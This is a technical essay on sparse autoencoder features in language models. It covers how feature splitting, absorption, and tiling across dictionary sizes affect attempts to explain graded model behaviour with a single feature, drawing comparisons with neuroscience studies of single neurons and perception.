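# Feature splitting, feature absorption and the attempt to explain graded behaviour by one dictionary feature

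## What it takes to link one feature to graded behaviour

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model to break those activations into parts, called features, that a person can name. One feature may become active on apostrophes, another on legal terms and court cases. Interpretability researchers often explain a behaviour by pointing to a single feature, which is most convincing when the behaviour is all or nothing. But plenty of behaviour changes by degrees. A model's advice on clothing shifts as the temperature in the prompt rises, and the chance that it starts a new line grows with the number of characters already on the current one. To explain a gradual change, a feature has to match the behaviour along the whole scale, which is a much stronger requirement than being active on the right topic.

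### From activations to features

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, the activation vector x, for every token. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, in which x has 512 and 1,024 entries respectively. A single entry rarely has one meaning. The usual hypothesis, called superposition, is that the model represents more properties than x has entries by giving each property a direction, and that the overlap between directions does little harm as long as few properties are present at once. An SAE is meant to recover those directions.

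It has two halves. The encoder computes one number for each feature i, its activation:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a learned vector, bᵢ a learned constant, and ReLU a function that returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum:

x̂ = f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_M(x)d_M

The vector dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, and many versions add a constant vector to the sum. Cunningham and colleagues used the same vector for wᵢ and dᵢ. Other SAEs learn them separately, so the direction that activates a feature can differ from the direction the feature adds to the sum. This matters for graded behaviour because wᵢ determines how the feature responds to a concept, while dᵢ determines how changing the feature affects the model.

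Training minimises a sum of two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, here the L1 penalty, which grows with the total amount of activation and is weighted by the coefficient λ. Without a sparsity penalty, the SAE could use every feature on every token, and the features would explain nothing. But the SAE could lower the L1 penalty without using fewer features by making all the activations tiny and the decoder directions huge. Cunningham and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each direction. A variant of the penalty in *Jumping Ahead* (2024) multiplies each activation by the length of its direction for the same purpose.

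M is the dictionary size, or width. Cunningham and colleagues express it as a ratio R to the length of x, so R = 2 gives a 512-dimensional model a dictionary of 1,024 features. L0 is the average number of features active on one token. The researcher chooses both numbers, directly or through λ, and both affect which features training produces.

In feature splitting, several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one feature in a small dictionary. In feature absorption, a broad feature fails to fire on inputs where a more specific feature carries its direction instead. A feature's label can be too broad even when neither has been diagnosed. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that was active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's prediction of a following "s". But it did not fire on all apostrophes, and two other features covered those in "we'll"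 and in "don't".

### The response curve of one feature

Let t be the value of a concept, say a temperature in degrees, and x(t) the model's activation vector on a sentence that mentions it. The response curve of a feature is its activation plotted against t:

f(t) = ReLU(w·x(t) + b)

The simplest case is one in which the concept moves the activation along a straight line, x(t) = x₀ + g(t)u, where u is a fixed direction and g(t) says how far along it each temperature lies. Substituting gives

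f(t) = ReLU(g(t)(w·u) + w·x₀ + b)

If w·u is positive, the feature is inactive until g(t) reaches −(w·x₀ + b)/(w·u). Above that point, its activation is linear in the projection w·x(t), but not necessarily in t. If the model spaces its values logarithmically, g(t) is a logarithm, and the response curve above the threshold is logarithmic too. On a straight path with steadily increasing g, a single ReLU feature can only produce a curve that stays at zero and then rises, or one that falls and then stays at zero. For the feature to be active around 20 degrees and inactive on both sides, the path x(t) must bend.

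So a flat stretch at zero is normal for a feature that works properly. On that stretch, the feature carries no information about the concept, whatever its label. Three common design choices also alter the curve without any splitting or absorption.

The L1 penalty shrinks activations. Suppose an input contains an amount a of some direction of length 1, and no other feature overlaps with it. The SAE then does best with the activation f that minimises (a − f)² + λf. Setting the derivative to zero gives f = a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. The penalty therefore subtracts a constant from every activation and makes the curve start at a higher value of the concept. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reviews several remedies for this shrinkage, including a scaling factor fitted to each feature afterwards. In the simple case above, such a factor could correct the curve's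 height at one point but not where it starts, because scaling leaves zero activations at zero.

JumpReLU replaces the ReLU with a function that returns zero for inputs below a positive threshold θ and leaves inputs above it unchanged. Each feature learns its own θ. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) says this cleanly separates whether a feature is active from how strongly it is active. The paper pairs JumpReLU with a penalty on the number of active features instead of the sum of their activations. Because that penalty doesn't depend on the size of the activations, it doesn't push them to shrink. The drawback is that each feature's response curve jumps from zero to θ at the threshold.

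A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero (*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, 2025), so it needs no sparsity penalty. Whether a feature stays active then depends on how strongly other features activate on the same token, which varies with the rest of the sentence. The same temperature can give a strong activation in a plain sentence and none in a sentence that strongly activates many other features. Strictly speaking, a TopK feature's response curve is defined only for a given set of sentences.

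Suppose, for example, that the amount of a "warm weather" direction is 0.1t − 1.5, that λ/2 = 0.3 for the L1 penalty, and that θ = 1 for JumpReLU.

| Temperature | ReLU, no shrinkage | ReLU with L1 | JumpReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16° | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 or 0, depending on the sentence |
| 20° | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 or 0, depending on the sentence |
| 26° | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 or 0, depending on the sentence |

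The curve begins at 15 degrees in the first column of activations, at 18 in the second and at 25 in the third. A researcher who saw only the JumpReLU curve might conclude that the feature means "hot", or that another feature responds to milder temperatures in its place. An easy way to check is to plot w·x + b before the cut-off. If it rises smoothly over the range where the feature is inactive, the activation function caused the gap. Averaging over sentences creates a different ambiguity, because a mean response that rises gradually with temperature may come from a feature that is fully active in a growing share of sentences and never partly active in any.

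The literature offers little help in choosing among these designs for explaining graded behaviour. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that TopK gave the best overall trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. *Jumping Ahead* later reported that JumpReLU matched or beat TopK in reconstruction at the same sparsity. Neither comparison measures whether a feature's response accurately tracks a continuous concept.

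### Behaviour curves and the single neuron

The other half of the link is the behaviour curve, which plots the model's output, such as the probability that it recommends a coat, against the same values of t. A threshold and a slope describe most such curves. The threshold is the value of t at which the behaviour changes, and the slope is how abruptly it changes.

Both come from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, where the curve is called the psychometric function. *Sense and the Single Neuron* (Parker and Newsome, 1998) explains that a change in sensitivity moves the curve sideways, while greater variability in the observer makes it shallower. Unlike an animal, a language model gives the probability of each next token directly, and the same prompt yields the same activations apart from numerical noise, so the variability that matters comes from differences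 between prompts.

Neuroscientists faced the one-unit question decades before anyone trained an SAE. Newsome, Britten and Movshon (1989), in *Neuronal correlates of a perceptual decision*, recorded single neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys while the animals made judgements about what they saw, and found that most neurons were as sensitive as the monkey or more so. The full account came from Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992), in *The Analysis of Visual Motion*. The recordings were from area MT, a region full of neurons that prefer one direction of motion. Three monkeys watched a cloud of flickering dots for two seconds, a percentage c of which moved coherently in one of two opposite directions, and then reported the direction with an eye movement. The proportion of correct answers followed the curve

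p = 1 − 0.5 exp[−(c/α)^β]

At c = 0 this gives 50 per cent correct, the accuracy expected from guessing. At the threshold, c = α, it gives 82 per cent correct, and β is the slope.

They built the same kind of curve for each neuron. At each value of c, they collected the spike counts for motion in the neuron's preferred direction and in the opposite direction, and computed how often a count from the first set would exceed one from the second. This is the score an observer would get by comparing the neuron with an otherwise identical one tuned to the opposite direction. The neuron's curve and the monkey's curve were in the same units and came from the same trials. In one experiment, the neuron had a threshold of 4.4 per cent and a slope of 1.30, against the monkey's 6.1 per cent and 1.17. The two curves were statistically indistinguishable for 109 of the 216 neurons. Over the whole sample,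 the average ratio of neuronal to behavioural threshold was 1.19, and the average ratio of slopes was almost exactly 1.

This impressive match showed that single neurons carry a signal with the right shape and sensitivity to support the behaviour, but not that the monkey relied on any one of them. Britten and colleagues had fitted the size, speed, position and direction of the display to each neuron in turn, so each was tested under the conditions that suited it best. From one experiment to the next, neuronal and behavioural thresholds correlated only weakly (r = 0.29), mostly because the three animals differed. In simulations, a monkey that summed just 16 independent neurons of this quality would have had a quarter of the real monkeys' threshold. Britten and colleagues concluded that the judgement rests either on a few independent neurons or on a large pool whose fluctuations are correlated,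 but they could not tell which from their curves. *A computational analysis of the relationship between neuronal and behavioral responses* (Shadlen, Britten and colleagues, 1996) presents a later model that pools the responses of many MT neurons.

The match between neuronal and behavioural thresholds also does not hold for every task. *A neural correlate of perceptual segmentation in macaque middle temporal cortical area* reports that, in a different motion judgement, neuronal thresholds averaged about 12 times the behavioural threshold in one monkey and 16 times in the other. Krug, Curnow and Parker (2016), in *Defining the V5/MT neuronal pool for perceptual decisions*, add that not all the neurons a stimulus activates contribute directly to perception.

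Showing that MT neurons affect choices required interventions. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) electrically stimulated visual area MT while monkeys judged the direction of motion. The monkeys then chose the stimulated neurons' preferred direction more often and more quickly. Because the current reached groups of neurons, the result is evidence that a population affects the choice, but it provides little evidence about any single cell.

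### Four requirements for a link

Parker and Newsome list seven criteria for claiming that a neuron, or a set of neurons, plays a critical part in a perceptual event. The criteria include comparable measurements of neuron and subject, neural responses reliable enough to account for the subject's precision, and measurable effects from both interfering with the neurons and removing them. The list reduces to four requirements when adapted to a feature and a graded behaviour.

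1. Coverage: the feature responds over the whole range in which the behaviour changes.
2. Prediction: the feature's response curve predicts the behaviour curve on held-out inputs, meaning sentences and values that played no part in choosing the feature or fitting the relation.
3. Removal: setting the feature to zero flattens the behaviour curve.
4. Graded change: raising or lowering the feature shifts the behaviour by degrees, in the direction that its response curve implies.

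Coverage is necessary because, if one feature explains the behaviour, the output must be some function h of its activation, p(t) = h(f(t)). Two temperatures with the same activation then get the same prediction, whatever h is. A feature that is inactive up to 15 degrees therefore cannot account for a change in behaviour between 0 and 10. A hump-shaped feature has the same activation at two temperatures on either side of its peak, so it cannot account for behaviour that keeps rising through the peak.

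Prediction should be tested more carefully than it usually is, because two curves that both rise with temperature will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated, and a flexible enough h can turn any steadily rising curve into any other. The relation should therefore have few adjustable parameters, such as a threshold and a slope, and should still hold when the sentences are reworded. A stricter test uses another of Parker and Newsome's criteria, that fluctuations in firing under identical stimuli should predict the subject's individual judgements. For a language model, this means holding the temperature fixed and checking whether sentences that activate the feature more also make the answer more likely.

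The last two requirements are about causes, and one formula covers both. To move feature i from its natural activation fᵢ to a chosen value f̄, the experimenter replaces x by

x′ = x + (f̄ − fᵢ)dᵢ

and lets the model continue. Setting f̄ = 0 is ablation. Trying a range of values tests for graded change. Cunningham and colleagues applied the same operation to sets of features in sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", importing activations from a version with a different name, and needed fewer edits than with principal components to bring the output to a given closeness to the target. The answer there is a name, so the experiment does not bear on change by degrees.

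Removing a feature and changing its activation by degrees can give different results. A feature may act as a gate, so that the model treats the number as a temperature only when the feature is on but takes the value from somewhere else. Removing such a feature flattens the curve, while doubling its activation does nothing. If removal instead lowers the probability of the answer by the same amount at every temperature, the feature contributes a constant and the dependence on temperature comes from something else. Experiments have to establish how real features respond to steering and ablation, and both tests must be run at points along the temperature scale, because an average effect over all inputs cannot separate these cases.

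### A warning from the psychophysics of magnitude

Coverage and prediction are easier to test than the causal requirements. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) gives good reason to test the causal requirements even after finding a clean curve inside the model. The study applies the methods of psychophysics to two pre-registered models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, in three domains: numbers from 1 to 1,000, durations from one second to a year, and distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. Its reference point is Weber's law, which holds that the smallest difference a person can notice is a fixed proportion of the magnitude. This proportion, called the Weber fraction, is between about 0.10 and 0.25 for human judgements of number.

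Cacioli first placed each magnitude in five carrier sentences, averaged the resulting activation vectors and measured the distances between the averages. If the spacing is logarithmic, 10 and 100 should be as far apart as 100 and 1,000, whereas linear spacing would make the second gap ten times the first. Across 16 layers, the logarithmic pattern fitted better in all 96 combinations of model, domain and layer. This evidence of structure is very consistent by the standards of interpretability, although Cacioli notes that other smooth compressions would produce similar correlations.

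The two pre-registered models, Llama and Mistral, had the same geometry, but only Llama showed the behaviour that the geometry suggests. The task was to pick the larger of two quantities, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75.2 per cent when the quantities differed by a ratio of 1.05 to 89.2 per cent at a ratio of 3, and its Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range. Mistral's was 0.53, and the absolute difference predicted its answers better than the ratio did. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which Cacioli added later as an exploratory check, had a Weber fraction of 0.18. These estimates are rough, and the 95 per cent interval for Llama's runs from 0.04 to 0.36.

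Both pre-registered models performed at chance on durations and distances, scoring between 47 and 50 per cent, even though logarithmic geometry was present throughout. This result is the least secure, but it also looks the most damaging for anyone who infers behaviour from a representation. The questions mixed units, so a model had to compare, say, "1 year" with "200 days", and the failure may reflect trouble with conversion. The pre-registered plan called for a single-unit version in that event, but Cacioli did not run it.

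The causal test used only numbers, so it does not depend on units. Cacioli fitted a direction that tracks the logarithm of the number, pushed the activations along it, and compared the change in the model's answers with the change from random directions. In layer 5 of Llama, an early layer, the magnitude direction had 4.1 times the effect of a random one, and the effect varied steadily with the size of the push. In layer 23, where the logarithmic geometry was clearest, the ratio was only 1.2. The early and late ratios were closer in Mistral, at 2.9 and 2.3. Even in Llama's early layer, the shift was under three percentage points. The paper gives two different absolute values for the late layer (0.001 in a table, 0.011 in the text), so the exact ratio there should be treated with some caution. Pushing along one straight direction could also miss an effect if the late layer uses magnitude in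 a more distributed way.

These results concern probe directions, and the study involved no SAE features. A linear probe is a regression trained on activations with the correct labels supplied. With 4,096 dimensions and only 26 numbers to fit, the probe was perfect at every layer, so many other directions would have fitted equally well. A probe has an easier task than a dictionary feature in one respect, because its training labels run from 1 to 1,000 and it therefore covers the scale by construction. An SAE is trained only for reconstruction and sparsity, and no term in its loss requires any one feature to cover a concept's full range.

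## How a larger dictionary divides a continuous concept

A larger SAE trained on the same activations has some new features, but it also splits some of the old ones into several. Bricken and colleagues (2023) reported this in a small one-layer model and named it feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same example, a feature for base64, which encodes computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. An SAE with 512 features had one that was active on all base64 text. With 4,096 features, the SAE had three for base64, one active mainly on letters, one on digits and one on strings that decode to ordinary text. With 16,384, it had many more.

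The narrower features also differ in their effects. In the 512-feature dictionary, a feature for the word "the" in mathematical prose raised the probability of words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the 16,384-feature dictionary, a version for machine learning raised "dataset" and "classifier", and one for algebra and topology raised "quotient" and "subgroup". A feature in the larger dictionary can also merge parts of several features from the smaller one, so the features don't form a strict tree.

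These examples all have natural boundaries, such as the one between letters and digits. Temperature is continuous, so if a larger dictionary replaces one "warm weather" feature with five, the boundaries between them come from something other than the concept.

### Two readings of splitting

*A list of 45 mech interp project ideas from Apollo Research*, posted on the Alignment Forum by the AI safety organisation's interpretability team, offers two explanations of feature splitting. The discrete explanation is that the model has a finite number of closely related features that respond to similar inputs and have similar effects. A small dictionary combines them into one feature, and a larger one lists them separately. The continuous explanation is that the model has one mostly continuous feature with several dimensions, which the dictionary divides into more pieces as it grows.

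A commenter on the list replied that these aren't different explanations. Every quantity in a computer is discrete, because floating-point numbers have finite precision, but also approximately continuous, because nobody expects a network to behave differently if real numbers replaced the rounded ones. On this view, no fact separates "continuous but approximated by pieces" from "discrete but very similar".

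Closely spaced discrete directions along a curve would look just like a curve, but for graded behaviour a researcher can still check for a difference. The activation vectors for 16, 17 and 18 degrees may lie in order along a path, with the vector for 17 between the other two, or they may form separate clusters with no order among them. If they form a path, the boundaries of a feature that covers 15 to 20 degrees are not special, and an SAE trained from a different random start might place them elsewhere. If they form clusters, the boundaries are part of the model's own representation. In both cases, one feature responds to only part of the scale, so it cannot account for behaviour across the whole scale.

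Enlarging the dictionary to see whether splitting stops can't settle which reading is right. On the discrete reading, splitting should stop once there are enough features, but further splitting can improve the training objective whatever the model contains.

### Why training rewards splitting

Leask and colleagues illustrate the reason with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square needs two active features. A dictionary of nine can have one for each combination, so a blue square needs only one. If "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles, the L1 penalty on a blue square falls from 2 to √2, about 1.41, with no loss of accuracy. The larger dictionary captures nothing new about the model, and it no longer has a feature for blue.

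Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, generalises the argument. Suppose that a dictionary rebuilds a point x, measured from the constant vector in the decoder, with two features whose directions have length 1:

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂

The length of x is less than f₁ + f₂ unless the two directions coincide. A single feature pointing in the direction of x could therefore reconstruct it equally well with an activation of ‖x‖, at a lower penalty. With unlimited features, the best solution gives every data point its own feature.

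Points on the same ray from the constant vector differ only in their distance from it, so one feature can represent them all by varying its activation. An optimal dictionary therefore needs at most one feature per ray, and fewer if it can ignore points very close to the constant vector. Dorrell tested this on two-dimensional data in the shape of a cross, and only four of the 30 available features became active, one for each arm. For data that vary along a single line, the best dictionary has one feature if the variable is at its minimum more than half the time. Otherwise it has two, which point in opposite directions.

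Dorrell's analysis also explains why a larger dictionary tends not to keep the broad feature alongside the narrow ones. In an optimal dictionary, no feature is active only when some other feature is active. A "labrador" feature that fires only on inputs where "dog" also fires breaks this rule. Splitting avoids this by replacing "dog" with breed features that don't overlap. The same would apply to a general "warm" feature and a narrower one for 20 to 25 degrees.

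These results describe an ideal dictionary under an L1 penalty, with no encoder to limit which inputs can activate a feature. Trained SAEs may not reach this ideal. The results still show that continued splitting is not evidence of a continuous concept, because nine combinations of colour and shape also produce it.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) provides further evidence by comparing transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input, with a method that decomposes the model's weights instead of its activations. It counts a unit as alive if it activates at least once in a million tokens. As the transcoders grew from roughly 4,000 to 32,000 units, the number alive rose almost in proportion. The weight decomposition used between 6,500 and 7,000 units however many were available. The number of live units alone doesn't show whether a dictionary is splitting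 features or finding new ones, but the paper reports separate evidence that the transcoders were splitting them. The two methods produce different kinds of unit, so the flat count doesn't give the true number of features in the model, but it suggests that much of the growth in live units comes from training dictionaries on activations.

The right dictionary size doesn't guarantee the right features, even when the data are discrete by construction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and dictionaries of exactly 3,200 features. Two common designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, explained about 67 per cent of the variance, but only three of the true directions had a close match in the dictionary (a cosine above 0.8). An ordinary TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of the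 true directions in the same setting. So a dictionary's design can matter as much as its size, and good reconstruction is weak evidence that its features are the model's own.

### How many features a continuous concept receives

A real dictionary has a limited number of features, so each feature used to divide temperature more finely is unavailable for something else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) analyse this competition in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, where a feature manifold is a concept whose values form a curve or surface in the space of activations.

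In their first experiment, they trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points around a circle of radius 1. As the number of features increased from 4 to 8 and then 24, each feature became active on a shorter arc, and the total loss kept falling slightly. The loss levelled off only with dozens of features. In this pattern, called tiling, each feature responds to a limited stretch of the concept, and the activations together indicate the position.

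They then reduce the training of a whole SAE to a problem of allocation. Let pᵢ be the fraction of inputs on which concept i is present, nᵢ the number of features that the SAE devotes to it, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) the loss that remains on that concept, including the sparsity penalty. If M is the dictionary size, training amounts to minimising

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

subject to n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + … = M. This works because Michaud and colleagues assume that each feature serves only one concept and that different concepts occupy subspaces at right angles, so that their losses simply add up. They acknowledge that absorption and overlapping directions break these assumptions in practice.

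For an all-or-nothing concept, the first feature reduces the loss from 1 to λ, and a second feature doesn't reduce it further. A dictionary with M features therefore does best by giving one feature to each of the M most frequent concepts, and a larger dictionary also covers rarer ones. For a continuous concept, each extra feature continues to reduce the loss. Michaud and colleagues model this with a power law, L(n) = n^(−β), where n is the number of features and a small β means that the loss falls slowly as features are added. Concept frequencies follow another power law, pᵢ ∝ i^(−(1+α)), where concept 1 is the most common and a large α means that frequency drops quickly as i increases.

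At the optimum, one more feature must reduce the total loss by the same amount wherever it goes. The reduction from giving it to concept i is about βpᵢnᵢ^(−β−1). Setting this equal for all concepts gives

nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−(1+α)/(1+β))

The outcome depends on whether the exponent (1+α)/(1+β) is above or below 1, or equivalently, whether α is larger or smaller than β. If α is smaller, the number of concepts with at least one feature grows in proportion to M. If α is larger, the common concepts keep a fixed share of the dictionary as it grows, and the number of concepts covered grows only as M^((1+β)/(1+α)). In one simulation, the most frequent concept was continuous and all the others were all-or-nothing. With β well below α, a dictionary of 100 million features covered just 3 million concepts, because almost all the remaining features tiled the continuous concept's manifold.

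Nobody knows α or β for a real language model. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on spheres of six to eight dimensions. For α, they tentatively borrowed exponents of 0.07 and 0.34 from studies of how language models improve with size. If α were 0.34 and β 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large would cover only about six times as many concepts.

They also try to estimate α from how often features fire in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. When they sort the features by frequency, the slopes are −0.57 and −0.74 in two dictionaries, which they take to suggest an α between 0.5 and 0.7. This seems to be a mistake, because the slope in their model is −(1+α), so these values would make α negative and put the SAEs on the harmless side of the threshold. As they acknowledge, the estimate is weak anyway, because splitting and tiling change how often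 each feature fires.

### When strength varies as well as position

In the circle experiment, all the points are the same distance from the centre. When Michaud and colleagues varied this distance between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling. The loss levelled off at about 2d features for a concept in d dimensions, so a ring in two dimensions needed about four. They interpret these features as a basis, with separate features for the positive and negative halves of each axis because activations can't be negative. JumpReLU SAEs behaved the same way. Michaud and colleagues regard this result as probably the strongest argument against the worry that manifolds will use up the dictionary's features, since real concepts are likely to vary in intensity.

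Dorrell's argument about rays would predict tiling here too. A ring has as many rays as a circle, and a feature aligned with each ray would still lower the penalty. The encoder probably accounts for the difference. Take a feature whose encoder vector has length 1 and points at angle c, and a data point at angle θ and distance r from the centre. The feature is active when

r cos(θ − c) > −b

On a circle, the distance r from the centre is constant, so a suitable negative bias b can confine the feature to as short an arc as desired. On a ring, where r varies, the same b gives a long arc for distant points and perhaps no arc at all for near ones. With b = 0, the arc no longer depends on r, but it covers half the ring. Four such features, at right angles, reconstruct every point exactly. A feature in a single-layer encoder can't both respond to a narrow range of positions and keep that range the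 same at every strength r.

The effect of a larger dictionary on a graded concept therefore depends on how the model codes the concept. If temperature is the strength of one direction, all temperatures lie on one ray, and a single feature may be enough in a dictionary of any size. If each temperature has its own position on a curve, each has its own ray, and a larger dictionary tends to tile the curve with features. In an intermediate case, temperatures lie on a curve but strength also varies a great deal from sentence to sentence, perhaps because some sentences mention the temperature only in passing. The SAE may then learn a few broad features, each covering a large part of the scale, but each feature's activation would depend on both the temperature and the strength of the mention.

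*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses synthetic mixtures of known manifolds to distinguish two extremes of tiling. In shattering, almost no features are active together on different parts of the manifold, so they cut it into separate pieces and each feature's response curve has sharp limits. In dilution, many overlapping features are active at each point and no small group accounts for the whole manifold, so it is hard to say which features belong to the concept.

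Michaud and colleagues leave open which case real SAEs are in, and their main evidence is indirect. If many features tile one curve, neighbouring decoder directions should be almost parallel, so they looked for pairs with a cosine close to 1. In the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few features had such a neighbour. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 features with a cosine above 0.97, but in the one they examined more closely, the nearest neighbour of each was dead, meaning it never fired in more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live features in these pairs responded to single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE began to tile a manifold there and some of the features then died during training. In SAEs trained on Inception-v1, an image model, a meaningful fraction of features did have near-parallel neighbours, though these may be duplicates.

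Searching for pairs of features with a cosine above 0.97 can rule out very fine tiling, but not coarse tiling. A cosine of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of 14 degrees. If six features evenly cover a quarter of a circle, adjacent features are 18 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.95, so the search would miss them, even though six features are enough that no single one covers the whole scale. Measuring response curves along an actual concept is a more direct test.

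### An illustration on a quarter circle

The difference is easiest to see in an invented example. Suppose that a concept runs from 0 to 90 and that the model represents the value θ as a point on an arc of radius 1:

x(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ)

A feature with an encoder vector of (0, 1) and no bias points at 90 degrees, and its activation is sin θ. The activation rises over the whole range, so each value of the concept produces a different activation, and a behaviour that depends on θ could in principle be a function of this one feature. But the activation rises by 0.17 between 0 and 10 degrees and by only 0.015 between 80 and 90, so a behaviour that changes sharply near the top of the scale would have to depend on very small differences in activation.

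Now suppose that a larger dictionary tiles the arc with six features centred on 0, 18, 36, 54, 72 and 90 degrees. Each is active within 18 degrees of its centre c:

f(θ) = ReLU(cos(θ − c) − cos 18°)

The feature at 36 degrees is active from 18 to 54 degrees and inactive on the other 60 per cent of the 90-degree range. Its activation rises up to 36 degrees and then falls, so it is the same at 30 as at 42. The two features at the ends are each active on only 18 degrees and inactive on 80 per cent of the range.

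The group still carries the information. One simple way to read it is to average the centres, weighting each by the activation of its feature. At 40 degrees, only the features at 36 and 54 are active. Their activations are

cos 4° − cos 18° = 0.0465

cos 14° − cos 18° = 0.0192

and the weighted mean is

(36 × 0.0465 + 54 × 0.0192) / (0.0465 + 0.0192) ≈ 41.3

The table gives the same calculation at other points. The activation of the feature at 36 is divided by its maximum, so it peaks at 1.

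| Value of the concept | Feature pointing at 90° | Feature centred on 36° | Weighted mean of the six centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0° |
| 20° | 0.34 | 0.21 | 21.1° |
| 40° | 0.64 | 0.95 | 41.3° |
| 60° | 0.87 | 0 | 60.9° |
| 80° | 0.98 | 0 | 80.3° |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 90° |

The error of 1.3 degrees at 40 arises because the response curves are rounded at the top. This gives the feature at 54 slightly too much weight and moves the mean towards the midpoint between the two centres. With triangular response curves of the same width, the mean would be exactly 40. The error is never much larger than 1.3 degrees, and the mean rises steadily with θ, so a researcher could remove the error with a fitted correction.

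The six features also show why variation in strength makes tiling less reliable. Their bias is −cos 18°, or −0.951. If a sentence reduced the length of x to 0.95, all six features would be inactive, even at their own centres. If another increased it to 1.2, each feature would be active within about 38 degrees of its centre rather than 18. The feature pointing at 90 degrees has no threshold, so its activation would scale with the length of x, but a weak 90 and a strong 60 could produce the same activation. Distinguishing them requires another feature, such as one that points at 0 and has the activation cos θ. The ratio of the two activations is tan θ, which doesn't depend on strength.

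Finding a feature that rises along the whole arc also depends partly on luck. If an SAE without a constant vector had only one feature for this concept, the best direction for reconstruction would be the middle of the arc, at 45 degrees. The feature's activation would be cos(θ − 45°), which is 0.71 at both ends and 1 in the middle. A researcher who saw only that it was active everywhere might call it the feature for the concept, even though it can't distinguish 20 degrees from 70.

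### Exchanging features between dictionaries

The colour and shape example shows that a larger dictionary can rearrange what a smaller one already has. A larger dictionary can also find things the smaller one missed. Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to distinguish these two effects. They applied it to eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and to two Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 features.

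Leask and colleagues stitch a feature by taking it from the larger dictionary and adding its contribution to the output of the smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the feature duplicates information that the smaller dictionary already represents. They call this a reconstruction feature, and it must replace something in the smaller dictionary rather than be added to it.

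Testing every combination would take too long, so a feature is instead counted as novel if its decoder direction has a cosine below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. By this rule, 657 (43 per cent) of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary were novel compared with the 768-feature dictionary. Adding the novel features to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10 per cent. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller dictionary had a cosine of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this feature was active than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher.

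To exchange the remaining features, Leask and colleagues linked every pair of features across the two dictionaries with a cosine similarity above 0.7, then swapped whole connected groups. This let them move from 768 features to 12,288 in steps. According to the main text, the swaps improved reconstruction on average, but according to an appendix, they generally increased the error. In both accounts the swaps lowered L0, so the larger dictionary represented similar information with fewer active features per token. In some groups, one feature simply split into two. In others, a feature from the larger dictionary resembled several from the smaller one, as a "blue square" feature would resemble both "blue" and "square".

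When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94 per cent of the features had a counterpart above the threshold, so the differences between sizes aren't mainly due to random variation in training. L0 rose only from 35.2 with 768 features to 43.9 with 98,304, so the average feature was active on about one token in 22 in the smallest dictionary and one in 2,200 in the largest. Part of this drop comes from new features for rare things, so the response curve for any particular concept didn't necessarily become a hundred times narrower. But the drop does suggest that a feature picked at random from a large dictionary is specialised and unlikely to cover a broad scale.

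### Breaking features into smaller parts

If features in a large dictionary are combinations, it should be possible to decompose them. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the dictionary with 49,152 features, treating each direction as one data point. The meta-SAE learned to reconstruct each direction from a dictionary of 2,304 meta-features, with about four active at a time. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for science, famous people, Germany and a few others, including one for words that begin with a capital E.

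To test whether such decompositions make sense, GPT-4o-mini was used to describe each feature and meta-feature. It was then given the descriptions of the meta-features active on one feature and asked to pick that feature from five candidates. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time on a sample of 1,000, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size, and replacing the meta-SAE's directions with those of the ordinary SAE made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate.

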